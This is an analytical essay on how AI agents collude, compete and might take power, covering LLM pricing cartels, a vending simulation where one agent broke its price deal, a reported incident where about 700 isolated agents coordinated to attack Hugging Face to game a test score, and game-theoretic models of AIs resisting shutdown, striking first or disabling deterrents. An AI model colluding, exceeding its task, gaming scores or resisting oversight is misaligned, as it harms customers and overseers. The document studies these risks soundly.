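In the best-known test with language models, *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. The agents couldn't communicate. Each saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn. Both were told to maximize long-run profit, and nothing in their instructions suggested collusion.

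The economists tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One repeated that the agent shouldn't undermine profitability, and the other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both. With the first, total profits came close to what a monopolist owning both firms would earn. Small differences in wording, which a firm might choose for innocent reasons, changed how much customers paid.

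High prices alone don't prove collusion, because an agent might fail to discover that undercutting is profitable. Hadfield and Koh cite research that attributes collusion by older learning algorithms to too little experimenting. Fish and colleagues found signs of something more deliberate. When one agent cut its price, the other tended to cut its own and raise it again only gradually. The researchers also restarted finished runs from an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with a warning to avoid a price war, and the agent then charged more. However, only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the agents' notes mentioned price wars, so explicit concern about them probably explains only part of the result.

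Fish and colleagues report that the main findings also hold for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, and for firms that use different kinds of pricing agent. This makes it less likely that the high prices resulted from errors that better models would avoid.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, which colluded less strongly. In this market, a unit costs 1 to make, the competitive price is about 1.47, and the monopoly price is about 1.93. When the instructions stressed profitability, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% above the monopoly price. With the other instructions, only 29% ended above the competitive price, and the average price was below that level.

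Garra then tested three remedies. Warning the agents lowered prices, but some stayed too high. Charging the agents for the expected cost of damages brought prices close to the competitive level. Adding a third seller that set random prices worked best. These results are encouraging for a regulator who can fine firms or admit new ones, but they don't help much against AIs that no government can punish.

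Evidence about language models' economic abilities goes out of date quickly. The September 2025 version of Hadfield and Koh's survey reported that almost all the language models in one study did barely better than guessing on problems about maximizing profit. The December version omits this result and GPT-4 Turbo's old score. The survey also cites evidence from outside the laboratory, from petrol stations in Germany that began using pricing algorithms in 2017. Those algorithms were not language models, so the German case shows that collusion by software can happen in a real market, but not how today's agents would behave there.

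### Cartels among simulated vending machines

Agents that can talk to each other form cartels openly. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, three buyers and three sellers, all language models, traded over eight rounds and could send messages. Every model tested used the messages to agree on minimum prices and enforce them.

AI agents don't always keep their agreements with each other. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 run competing vending machines on a simulated San Francisco street. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), they ran the machines for a simulated year and could email each other under pseudonyms. In an account quoted by Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks at $1.50, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15.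 After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

If customers always choose the cheapest machine, undercutting the others by one cent nearly triples Sol's profit, because Sol gets all the customers instead of a third of them and earns only a cent less on each drink. TechFeed reports that Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. In a separate test without rivals, Opus 5 averaged about $11,200. The tests differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that competition cost the agents money despite their attempts to limit it.

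Willingness to collude varies even among one developer's models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 still took part in cartels, but less than earlier models did. A later Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, was the only one to propose price fixing when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. It also planned to make a competitor depend on buying supplies from it, which would have let it dictate that competitor's prices. These results come from small numbers of runs in games that reward only money, but they suggest that collusion depends partly on training, which developers can change, and that newer models won't necessarily be less inclined to collude.

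### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents cooperated on a far larger scale without being asked to. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them made contact and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

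Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. They still wanted a passing score, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. A few agents assigned work to the rest, though the group sometimes broke down into conflicts. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for some hours before the attack joined in. METR found that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group's efforts and were generally inclined to help other agents.

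Some agents even risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn something. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators but giving her personal view, writes that agents didn't free ride and often helped their peers with no particular benefit to their own task. The pricing model can't easily explain this, because it predicts that an agent close to the end of its run will stop cooperating when nobody can reward or punish it later. For the riskiest work in the incident, agents recruited others that were running out of time and had little left to lose, even though those agents had nothing to gain by helping.

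The incident shows that hundreds of agents from one developer can organize themselves without a human plan and despite measures meant to separate them. It is weaker evidence about competing agents, because one agent's passing score didn't lower another's. An agent therefore lost little by helping others, and a method of cheating that worked for one could work for all. The vending agents, by contrast, were competing for the same customers. The 90% figure also covers only agents that had found the message board and stayed there, a small fraction of the agents OpenAI had launched.

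The incident also provides little evidence about how agents from rival developers would behave, because none took part. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the report, most of the activity came from a single internal OpenAI model, and roughly 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol is also the model that broke its promise in the vending test. In that test, it faced unfamiliar agents, couldn't tell which models they were, and did better when they did worse. A useful experiment would give agents from several developers a task where they could all succeed together, and copies of one model a task where only one could win. This would help separate the effect of being copies from the effect of having no reason to compete.

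### The Berlin Conference

Strong powers can compete for territory without competing for the people who live there. From November 1884 to February 1885, representatives of thirteen European states and the United States met in Berlin to agree on rules for trade and expansion in Africa. No African ruler took part. The powers agreed that any of them claiming a new stretch of African coast should notify the others and establish real authority there. Most of the borders came from separate deals between pairs of powers before and after the conference. Between the 1870s and 1914, European control grew from about a tenth of the continent to about nine tenths.

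For a while before that, competition among Europeans had given some Africans something to sell. In the early 1880s, French and Belgian agents raced up the Congo River, offering chiefs cloth and other goods for their marks on treaties. The agents wanted the treaties mainly as claims to show other Europeans, and once the other powers recognized a claim, the chief had no other bidder.

This case fits the conditions for collusion fairly well. There were few serious contenders, they dealt with each other constantly, and they could easily see a foreign army or flag. An agreement on territory is easier to police than one on price because nobody can enter territory secretly for long. Language models have made similar divisions on a small scale. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that competed in several goods divided the markets between them instead of competing for each one.

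The arrangement in Africa did not end rivalry among the European powers. Britain and France nearly went to war over Fashoda, in Sudan, in 1898. Emperor Menelik II of Ethiopia, who already had an army and a state, took advantage of the rivalry by buying guns from several powers, and he defeated an Italian invasion in 1896.

The European powers preferred dividing territory to bidding for people's favour because they mostly wanted land, minerals, trade routes and forced labour. AIs that wanted land and energy would have the same reason to draw borders. AIs that needed people's willing cooperation would have more reason to keep bidding, although even they would gain by agreeing not to. The comparison also assumes that AIs could trust each other to keep a deal, which may not be true. European governments had centuries of diplomatic practice and could usually tell who was breaking a deal, while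 AIs from rival developers would have to build that trust.

### Cortés and his allies

The conquest of Mexico shows how a small force can use divisions among the people it conquers. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. The Mexica, who ruled the Aztec Empire from Tenochtitlan, took tribute from many of their neighbours and were at war with others. The city-state of Tlaxcala fought Cortés at first and then joined him. When he besieged Tenochtitlan in 1521, he had fewer than 1,000 Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies. Smallpox had arrived the year before and killed a large part of the city's population.

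In this comparison, a misaligned AI corresponds to Cortés, and rival countries or companies correspond to Tlaxcala and the Mexica. A government losing to a neighbour might accept an AI's help without trusting it. Allying with Cortés was reasonable given what the Tlaxcalans knew, because the Mexica were a familiar threat and the Spaniards were few. The Spanish crown rewarded Tlaxcala with self-government and relief from some tribute, but colonial officials weakened those privileges over time.

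The Spaniards were divided too. In 1520, the governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez with a larger force to arrest Cortés. According to Spanish accounts, the Mexica ruler Moctezuma, then Cortés's captive, secretly sent Narváez gifts and messages, apparently hoping to use one against the other. Cortés captured Narváez in a night attack, and most of the defeated men joined him because he could offer them a share of Mexican gold. Although the two Spaniards were real rivals, their conflict left the Mexica facing a larger army outside Tenochtitlan.

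Disease contributed heavily to the conquest of Mexico, so the conquest is poor evidence of how few agents could defeat a society, but it is better evidence about alliances. Moctezuma could not outbid Cortés for Narváez's men because Cortés could promise them Moctezuma's own wealth. People who tried to hire one AI against another would have the same problem if the AIs expected to take everything anyway.

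## War, trade and legal rights for AIs

People who expect AIs to overpower them have a reason to shut the AIs down while they still can, and an AI that foresees this has a reason to strike first. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that current law makes such a conflict more likely, and that giving AIs some of the legal rights companies have would make it less likely. They consider misaligned AIs that are too powerful for people to switch off reliably but not powerful enough to be sure of winning a war. Peter Salib is a law professor, and Simon Goldstein is the philosopher who, with Kirk-Giannini, tentatively prefers many AIs to one.

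### Why present law favours an attack

Today an AI is its developer's property. Any computing power the AI spends on its own goals is a loss to the developer, so the developer would rather replace an AI that shares 40% of the developer's goals with one that shares 80%. The old AI can't pursue its goals once it is shut down, so it has a reason to resist. The government would side with the developer. The developer gets the whole benefit of a shutdown, but an AI that fights back could harm other people too.

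In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side can either attack the other, trying to disable it permanently, or ignore it and go about its own business.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking earns it 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent, and 1,000 instead of 0 against a hostile one. So both attack, and each gets a third of what it would have had under peace. Threatening to punish the AI for attacking doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down.

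Salib and Goldstein chose these payoffs for illustration and deliberately picked the hardest case. If a lone attacker got only 2,500, perhaps because the war destroyed most of what it wanted, neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent.

### A right not to be harmed

One possible remedy, similar to laws against animal cruelty, would stop developers from deleting an AI or changing its goals but still let them make it work for them full time. In Salib and Goldstein's example, the AI then gets 1,500 if it obeys, and humans get 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get from a war, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone, so there is a kind of peace. But this peace lasts only while people exploit the AI. If they became kinder and left it alone, it could get 5,000 by attacking them.

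The arrangement also works only if the two payoffs add up to more than 4,000, because the AI needs more than 1,000 and humans need more than 3,000. In the example, they add up to 5,000.

Salib and Goldstein also object that the AI wouldn't trust the promise. Everything this right gives the AI comes out of what humans would otherwise have, so humans will be tempted to withdraw the right once it requires them to give up a lot, and even more tempted if they think the AI is getting stronger.

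### Trade that pays better than conquest

Salib and Goldstein propose three rights for AIs instead: to make contracts, to own property and to sue over harm. Suppose a seller values some goods at 1, a buyer values them at 6, and they agree on a price of 3. Each gets 3 if both keep the bargain. Without courts, either could do better by taking what the other hands over and giving nothing back, so neither will go first and no trade happens. A court that makes cheaters pay damages removes the incentive to cheat.

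An AI could make the same kind of bargain by designing a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. Under current law, the customer could refuse to provide the computing time, and the developer could confiscate whatever the AI earned. The AI therefore needs property rights to keep its earnings. It also needs the right to sue, because otherwise a customer could threaten to destroy it unless it worked for nothing.

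The most obvious contract, in which each side promises not to attack the other, would be useless because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein instead rely on ordinary trade to give both sides a reason to keep the peace. A side that attacks alone gains 5,000 once, while a trade earns each side only 3 but leaves both able to trade again. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it would have gained by attacking.

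This calculation treats a trade in the distant future as worth as much as one today. With a discount factor of δ from one trade to the next, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Salib and Goldstein are therefore wrong that discounting the future would in general just mean that more trades were needed. An agent that values next year at 0.9 of this year would need about 176 such trades a year, so a year's trade must be worth at least a tenth of what the agent could get by attacking.

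Even if trade is worth more than an attack, each side will attack if it expects the other to. The more profitable trade is, the less trust peace requires. If all future trade is worth 10,000 to each side, a side should trade unless it puts the chance of being attacked above 83%. If trade is worth 5,100, it should attack if it puts that chance at just 10%.

Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant the rights early, while AIs are still weak. People could force weak AIs to work, so paying them instead would be a costly sign of good faith. But Salib and Goldstein also say that early rights would do little harm, because people would unite to override those rights if AIs did something frightening. An AI that read this would have less reason to trust the rights.

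They also cite evidence that trade promotes peace. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. Most studies of countries find that the more they trade, the less they fight. But Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. And in all these cases, neither side could easily replace the other with a machine.

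### What corporations can and can't show

Nearly every legal system already gives these three rights to corporations, which aren't human and have their own aims. Salib and Goldstein infer from this that the law can grant such rights without deciding whether the holder is conscious. Ehrett (2026) also notes, in the critical appraisal *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, that a case for AI personhood could build on corporate rights.

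Corporations have duties as well as rights. A company that sells shares to the public has to publish its accounts, and a court can fine it because it owns property. An AI that owned property would also have something to lose. Foreign companies can enforce contracts in American courts even though they can't vote, and Salib and Goldstein observe that governments rarely tax them into ruin, because that would end the trade. But governments do sometimes seize assets that a foreign company can't move, as Mexico did to foreign oil companies in 1938.

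The main weakness of the comparison is that a corporation acts through people. Its directors can go to prison and its staff can refuse an order. Even so, a corporation that is stronger than the people around it can rule them. The East India Company, which English merchants founded in 1600 to trade with Asia, had about 200,000 soldiers in the early nineteenth century and ruled much of India. Parliament could restrain the Company, and took over its territories in 1858, because the directors and most of the shareholders lived under British law. The Indians it taxed had no such power.

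### Why fighting needs an explanation

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) points out that war is puzzling even between enemies. It destroys things that both sides want, so there should be a settlement that both prefer. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a simple formula. If one side would win everything with probability p, and fighting destroys a fraction d of what is at stake, the two sides can expect p(1 − d) and (1 − p)(1 − d) from a war. These add up to 1 − d, so a peaceful division can give each side what it expects from war and still leave d to share. If each side has an even chance and war would destroy 20%, each expects 40% from fighting, and both prefer a settlement that gives each of them half.

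Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational leaders might still fight. They may hide their strength or their resolve to get a better deal, so the other side offers too little. Or they may see a good deal but be unable to trust each other to keep it.

Salib and Goldstein want to deny AIs full rights to privacy, partly so that humans and AIs don't misjudge each other's strength. But better information doesn't always bring peace. Powell describes how Britain made concessions to Hitler in the 1930s while it was unsure what he wanted, then fought once it concluded that he wanted more than it would ever be willing to give. People who learned exactly what a misaligned AI wanted might come to the same conclusion.

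### Attacking before the balance shifts

Suppose humans and an AI divide an income of 1 every year, forever. Both have a discount factor of 0.9, so a constant yearly income is worth ten times its amount. The winner of a war gets the whole income permanently, and the war reduces each side's income by 0.1 a year. Humans would win with probability 0.7 today, but only 0.1 from next year on.

If humans attack now, they can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 a year, which is worth 6 today. If they keep the peace, they get at most 1 this year, which is the whole total. From next year, the AI could get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 a year by fighting, so it will demand at least that much. Humans then keep at most 0.2 a year, which is worth 0.2 × 0.9/0.1 = 1.8 today. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 1.8 = 2.8 to them, so they attack.

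The AI would willingly make concessions to avoid this war, which is worth only 2 to it. If it could commit to leaving humans 0.65 a year forever, peace would be worth 6.5 to them and 3.5 to the AI. But humans can't believe that promise, because the AI could get 0.8 a year by breaking it. Fearon therefore blames preventive wars on this inability to commit rather than on the growth of a rival's power itself.

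Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power are dangerous. In the example, if humans' chance of winning fell only to 0.5, the AI could demand just 0.4 a year, and peace would be worth up to 6.4 to humans. If the chance fell to 0.1 in equal steps over seven years, humans could take the whole total during those years, and peace would be worth up to 6.17 to them. The AI would accept this because it would gain later. Slowing AI progress could therefore prevent a war even if AIs ended up just as strong.

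Powell adds that a country may also attack because deterring a rival forever costs too much. Suppose humans receive 0.7 a year and their chance of winning a war stays at 0.7, but they have to spend 0.15 a year guarding against the AI. Peace is then worth 5.5 to them, which is less than the 6 that war is still worth.

### Whether rights could bind a stronger AI

A court can enforce a contract only against someone weaker than the government behind it. Legal rights could therefore stop a developer from cheating an AI, but they couldn't stop an AI stronger than the government from taking what it wanted. Such an AI would keep its agreements only if it benefited from doing so, or if it needed the kind of shared law Hanson describes to deal with other AIs.

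Salib and Goldstein think trade can overcome the danger of a shift in power, because they see that danger as a feature of conflicts in which one side's gain is the other's loss. But in the worked example, peace already produces more than war, 10 in total instead of 8, and humans still attack. Suppose trade adds g to each year's total, and a war would end that gain. If humans get all of the gain, peace is worth up to 2.8 + 10g to them, so g must be above 0.32 to prevent the war. If they get half, it must be above 0.64. Trade with AIs would therefore have to raise each year's total by about a third to two thirds, and a stronger AI might not leave people even half of the gain.

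Peace also requires people to expect trade to continue. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their peaceful outcome requires a game with no fixed last round. If both sides knew when AIs would stop needing people, peace would break down for the same reason a cartel does when its members know which month will be its last.

A physical threat could restrain a strong AI even though the law can't. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs ever attacked. If this raised the AI's losses from war from 0.1 to 0.5 a year, the AI could demand only 0.4 a year once it was strong, and peace would again be worth up to 6.4 to humans. But the AI would have a strong incentive to disable the system first or to build secret chip factories.

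### Objections to the proposal

The gains from trade may shrink as AIs improve. Salib and Goldstein reply with Noah Smith's argument that people can still sell their work if AIs are short of chips. They concede that an AI short of energy would do better to seize the power stations than to trade. They hope that a more capable AI would end the energy shortage, perhaps with fusion reactors, and that people would keep finding new skills to sell. Neither is guaranteed. Even an AI short of advanced chips might prefer a robot that ran on cheap ones to a human worker.

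Rights could also help AIs win a war, because an AI that earns money can spend it on weapons, lobbying or research that makes it more capable. In Salib and Goldstein's model, a moderately powerful AI attacks if it has no rights, so granting them can at worst postpone the war. They admit that a later war might be harder for people to win, and this could outweigh the benefit if war wasn't certain without rights. Suppose that without rights there is a 30% chance of war, and people would lose 30% of the time, so their chance of defeat is 9%. If rights halve the chance of war but delay it until people would lose 90% of the time, the chance of defeat rises to 13.5%.

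Salib and Goldstein would guard against this by attaching duties to the rights. AIs could not buy weapons or political influence, or improve themselves without human oversight, and they would have no right to copy themselves. They might have to record how they used computing power and share copies of their own software with regulators. Fines would depend on how far an offence helped an AI escape control, since many of these offences do no immediate harm. If these rules worked, they would slow the shift in power that makes people attack early, but developers could still build stronger AIs.

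If there are several AIs, people might suffer in wars between them. Salib and Goldstein treat AIs as a single player, because copies of the first powerful AI might share its goals and its success might discourage investment in others. If rivals do appear, they have the same reason people do to attack a fast-improving AI early. Misaligned AIs would weigh their own losses in a war, but not the harm to people living nearby.

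Developers might also refuse to build AIs that own their earnings. Salib and Goldstein accept that no company is likely to give an outdated AI a bank account unless the law requires it, but they think an AI might be worth more to people as a trading partner than as a captive. Suppose an AI costs $10 billion to train, its investors want a 10% annual return, and it earns $1.5 billion a year. The law could let the developer collect $1 billion and leave the AI $500 million. Investors would still prefer an otherwise identical AI without rights, which would pay them the full $1.5 billion as long as it obeyed. Unless every country with advanced AI developers adopted the rule, investment would tend to go where AIs had no rights.

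### Votes granted under threat of revolt

Ruling groups have in the past given rights to people they feared. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain the spread of the vote in nineteenth-century Europe this way. Workers could credibly threaten a revolution only during occasional crises, and they knew that the elite could take back its concessions once the crisis passed. The vote gave them lasting influence over taxes and spending, so it was a more believable promise than a temporary handout. Powell argues that their model relies on the same mechanism as his account of war, a rapid shift in power between sides that can't make commitments.

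In 1831, after the House of Lords rejected a bill to extend the vote, rioters burned Nottingham Castle and part of Bristol. Parliament passed the Reform Act the next year, but it mainly helped middle-class men. Most working men did not get the vote until 1867 or 1884.

This history supports the idea that granting a right can prevent a revolt, but it isn't evidence for the particular rights that Salib and Goldstein propose. British working men could own property, make contracts and sue long before they could vote, and those rights hadn't ended the threat of revolution. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on whether AIs should vote. Without political power, AIs might doubt that their other rights would last.

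The comparison also gets the commitment problem backwards. In Britain, the workers couldn't trust the elite, which would be strong again after the crisis, whereas in the worked example people can't trust the AI, which will be strong later. Giving the AI rights may help it trust people, but people attack because they can't trust it.

A closer comparison is a ruling minority that hands power to a majority and asks for guarantees. White Rhodesians did this in 1979, after years of guerrilla war. Zimbabwe's new constitution reserved 20 of the 100 seats in the lower house for white voters, and for ten years it barred the government from taking land without paying for it. White farmers kept most of their land for two decades. In 2000, the government lost a referendum and began to back the seizure of their farms. Those farms produced much of the country's exports, and tobacco output fell by more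 than two thirds over the next eight years. In South Africa, where white rule ended in 1994, the new constitution also protected property, and most white owners have kept theirs.

The two cases suggest that a stronger side may keep its promises for a long time, but that profitable trade won't always stop it from breaking them. Zimbabwe's rulers seized the farms when they feared losing power, which fits Thompson's argument that a ruler with a short time horizon takes everything. Many of the farmers could at least move abroad. Zimbabwe's government still needed workers, foreign lenders and other countries' goods, while an AI strong enough to ignore the courts might need nothing from anyone.

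## Market selection among machines that make machines

People could lose everything to machines that never rob, outbid or attack them. In Ely and Szentes's model, people own every firm and all the electricity, and they can unplug any machine. The machines only make goods and copies of themselves, without planning or bargaining, and some make more copies than others.

### Copies first, goods second

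The economy produces output from hardware and a fixed supply of electricity. Output can become consumption goods or new hardware. Hardware lasts for one period, so some output has to go into replacing it. A machine is a unit of hardware with software on it, and the software is described by one number, h. The machine first makes h copies of itself, each with the same software, then turns the rest of its output into consumption goods. A firm chooses how much electricity its machine gets but can't change h.

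For a worked example, let output be

F = 4HE/(H + E),

where H is the number of machines and E = 1 is the supply of electricity, both in millions. One million machines produce 2 million units of output. Replacing the machines takes 1 million, and people consume the other million, which is the most this economy can offer them. Two million machines would produce 2.67 million units and need 2 million for replacements. Three million would produce 3 million and need all of it, because each would have a third of a unit of electricity, just enough to copy itself once. (Ely and Szentes assume that the first trace of each input is infinitely productive. Here it adds only 4 units of output per unit of input, which makes no difference to the results below.)

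The best machine therefore has h = 1. It replaces itself and then makes one unit of goods. Ely and Szentes ask what happens if a copying error changes the software of a few machines, so that they make, say, 1.1 copies.

### Software that buyers can read

If buyers can see h, each kind of machine has its own price. Suppose a unit of electricity costs 1, an ordinary machine sells for 1, and nobody pays anything for a variant that makes more than one copy of itself. A firm that runs an ordinary machine spends 1 on the machine and 1 on electricity. It gets goods worth 1 and a new machine worth 1, so it breaks even. A firm that runs the variant gets goods worth 0.9 and 1.1 copies that it can't sell. This doesn't cover the electricity, so the firm doesn't run the variant, and it has no descendants.

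Readable software makes this outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it. If buyers paid 1 for every machine regardless of its software, the firm with the variant would also break even, with 0.9 units of goods and copies worth 1.1, and the variant would spread. Ely and Szentes prove that some set of prices prevents this, but they don't show how a market would arrive at those prices.

### Software that nobody can read

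If buyers can't see h, all machines sell for the same price and get the same amount of electricity. Any machine that makes more than one copy then multiplies faster than the rest. Suppose 1,000 of the first million machines make 1.1 copies each and nobody reacts, so every machine keeps running and they share the electricity equally.

| Generation | Variant's share of machines | Machines (millions) | Consumption (millions) |
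|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 11% | 1.12 | 0.98 |
| 60 | 23% | 1.30 | 0.93 |
| 70 | 44% | 1.79 | 0.70 |
| 80 | 66% | 2.91 | 0.02 |

The variant makes up half of all machines after about 72 generations, because the ratio of variants to ordinary machines starts at 1 to 999 and grows by 10% each generation. Consumption falls by only 2% in the first 50 generations, then almost to zero in the next 30. About a million ordinary machines still exist in generation 80, but each gets so little electricity that it can do little more than copy itself.

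The same shortage of electricity makes the final state stable. With 3 million machines, none has enough electricity for more than one copy, so no new variant can outgrow the others. In Ely and Szentes's version of this state, every machine uses all its output to make copies. People still own the electricity, but its price is zero because it no longer produces anything they want. Korinek's machine-only economy looks similar, but people disappear from it because machines own the land.

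Ely and Szentes work out which equilibria can survive a small invasion but don't trace the path from one to another. Real firms would probably not let the number of machines triple, since the surplus machines lose money. Suppose instead that firms can't tell which machines are the variant, so they scrap surplus copies at random and keep a million machines running. The variant still reaches half the population in about 72 generations, but consumption is then down by only 5%, and by 10% once the variant has taken over. Random scrapping slows the decline but doesn't stop it, because a machine that makes 1.2 copies can then displace the one that makes 1.1, and so on, until the machines make two copies each and no goods.

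### Readings that are almost exact

Buyers would normally know something about a machine from its record. Suppose they see a reading of how many copies its parent made. The reading is off by at most 0.1, and the larger an error is, the rarer it is. An ordinary parent gives a reading between 0.9 and 1.1, so buyers can be sure a parent was a variant only if the reading is above 1.1. Assume they then scrap all its copies, which is the harshest response available to them.

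| Copies a variant makes | Chance that buyers catch it | Average number of surviving copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 50% | 0.55 |
| 1.02 | 2% | 0.9996 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.00495 |
| 1.001 | 0.005% | 1.00095 |

Variants with large deviations die out, but one with a small enough deviation always spreads, because the chance of being caught falls faster than the advantage as the deviation shrinks. For example, going from 1.02 copies to 1.01 halves the variant's advantage but cuts its chance of being caught to a quarter.

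Ely and Szentes's proof is a general version of this table. If no error is larger than a, and G(x) is the probability that an error is at most x, a variant has at least

h × G(1 + a − h)

surviving copies. At h = 1 this equals 1, the same as for an ordinary machine. Its slope there is 1 − g(a), where g(a) is the probability density of the largest possible error. They assume that this density fades smoothly to zero at the edge, so the slope is 1, and some machine with h slightly above 1 must have more than one surviving copy. However accurate the readings are, as long as they aren't perfect, the only stable equilibrium is the one without consumption.

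More accurate readings slow the takeover, though the theorem doesn't address speed. With the readings in the table, the fastest successful variant makes about 1.01 copies and needs about 1,400 generations to go from 0.1% of machines to half. If the readings were ten times as accurate, the fastest successful variant would make 1.0001 copies and need about 138,000 generations. If a generation lasted a week, the takeover would be delayed by 27 years with the readings in the table and by more than 2,600 years with the more accurate ones.

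The theorem also depends on how the errors are distributed. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely and none were larger, buyers would catch the 1.01 variant 5% of the time, and it would shrink by 4% per generation.

A bigger weakness is that buyers in the model never scrap a machine that might be ordinary. They believe that every machine on the market is ordinary, so they attribute a reading of 1.099 to chance. If a regulator made firms scrap every machine whose parent gave a reading above 1.095, the machines that multiplied fastest would be those that made about 1.005 copies, because any that made more would lose more descendants to scrapping than they gained from the extra copying. Firms would scrap about one machine in 200, and consumption would settle at about 0.995 million instead of zero. So slightly imperfect information leads to collapse only if nobody is willing to scrap a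 few good machines as a precaution.

### What else the collapse depends on

The machines in the model pass on their own software. At present, a company instead trains an AI model once and installs the same file on all its servers, so a fault in one server's copy doesn't spread to the others. Even occasional reinstallation from a trusted original would help a great deal. If firms did this every ten generations, a variant that made 1.1 copies and started from 0.1% each time would never exceed about 0.26%. But this requires an original that people have good reason to trust, and someone other than the variants to install it. Ely and Szentes's own example of machines making machines is the use of AI to train AI. If each model helps design its successor, there may be no fixed original to go back to.

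Firms in the model also learn nothing from falling consumption. For the first 50 generations in the example, there would be little to learn from, and a firm that did notice the fall couldn't tell whether its own machines were the cause. Later, though, people would pay a great deal for scarce goods, and a firm could look for machines that still made them. It could give a few machines a full unit of electricity each and count what they made. An ordinary machine would make one copy and one unit of goods, while a machine that only copied itself would make two copies. Even an imprecise measurement would show the difference. With such tests, a series of partial declines and recoveries seems more likely than a permanent fall to zero.

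Marginal Revolution's 2023 post on Ely and Szentes proposes other changes to the model. One is to add costs that rise with scale, which would make it harder for machines to keep multiplying. This helps less than it seems to, because the collapse doesn't require endless growth. In the example, it is complete at 3 million machines. Another proposal is to offer machines better contracts instead of only destroying the ones that buyers catch. That could work for AI agents with aims of their own, and Pinter finds that prices can restrain such agents if their aims stay fixed. But payment wouldn't change the behavior of a machine that always makes 1.1 copies. The post also suggests variants that multiply at the expense of other machines instead of people, which might happen if different machines needed different inputs.

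### Selfish machines and docile cattle

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues more broadly that populations of AI systems can meet the requirements for natural selection, which are variation, inheritance and differences in how well the variants spread. He argues that companies and armies under pressure from rivals will adopt whichever AIs do best, and he expects these to be AIs that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power. The AIs he describes compete directly with people, whereas Ely and Szentes's machines only assist them.

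Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that the outcome depends on who does the selecting. Wild animals are selfish because nobody chose which of them would reproduce, whereas breeders made dogs and cattle docile by choosing which ones did. AI developers can also plan ahead and select for obedience and non-aggression, so even a ruthless market need not produce selfish AIs. In his summary of the paper, Boudry writes that Friederich is much more worried about AI than he is, and that each had spent years trying to persuade the other.

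Breeding for docility can work quickly. In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia, letting only the tamest reproduce. After ten generations, 18% of the pups were eager for human company, and after twenty, 35% were.

But breeders sometimes want aggression. Spanish ranchers breed cattle to fight in the ring, and police forces want dogs that will bite. An army choosing among AIs might want aggression too.

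A breeder can also get an unwanted trait along with a wanted one. Hens bred for their own egg-laying often pecked their cage-mates to death. In the 1990s, the geneticist William Muir selected whole cages that laid well instead of individual hens, and yearly deaths fell from 68% to 9% within a few generations. A firm that keeps whichever AI agent earns the most is selecting agents individually, as earlier breeders selected hens. In the vending-machine simulation, the agent that broke its own price agreement finished with the most money.

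Selection can also produce things that only look right. Farmers who weed rice by hand pull up whatever doesn't resemble rice, and in East Asia a type of barnyard grass now looks so much like young rice that weeders miss it. This is close to Ely and Szentes's case, in which the variants most like the ordinary machine are the most likely to survive. An AI could go further than the grass by behaving well whenever it suspected a test, which Belyaev's foxes couldn't do because they didn't know that tameness would get them bred.

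I think Boudry and Friederich are right that selection by people differs from blind selection. But the breeding of dogs and cattle is reassuring only about traits that the breeder both wants and can check.

### Whether AIs could keep each other in line

Chassang's model of sharing among AIs assumes that people have already lost all control over which AIs multiply. AI farmers grow either barley or hops, and each needs a partner with the other crop to make beer. Each farmer divides its beer between people and expanding its farm. Farms that expand more leave more descendants, so selection works against sharing with people. Each farmer follows a short written constitution that possible partners can read before they trade.

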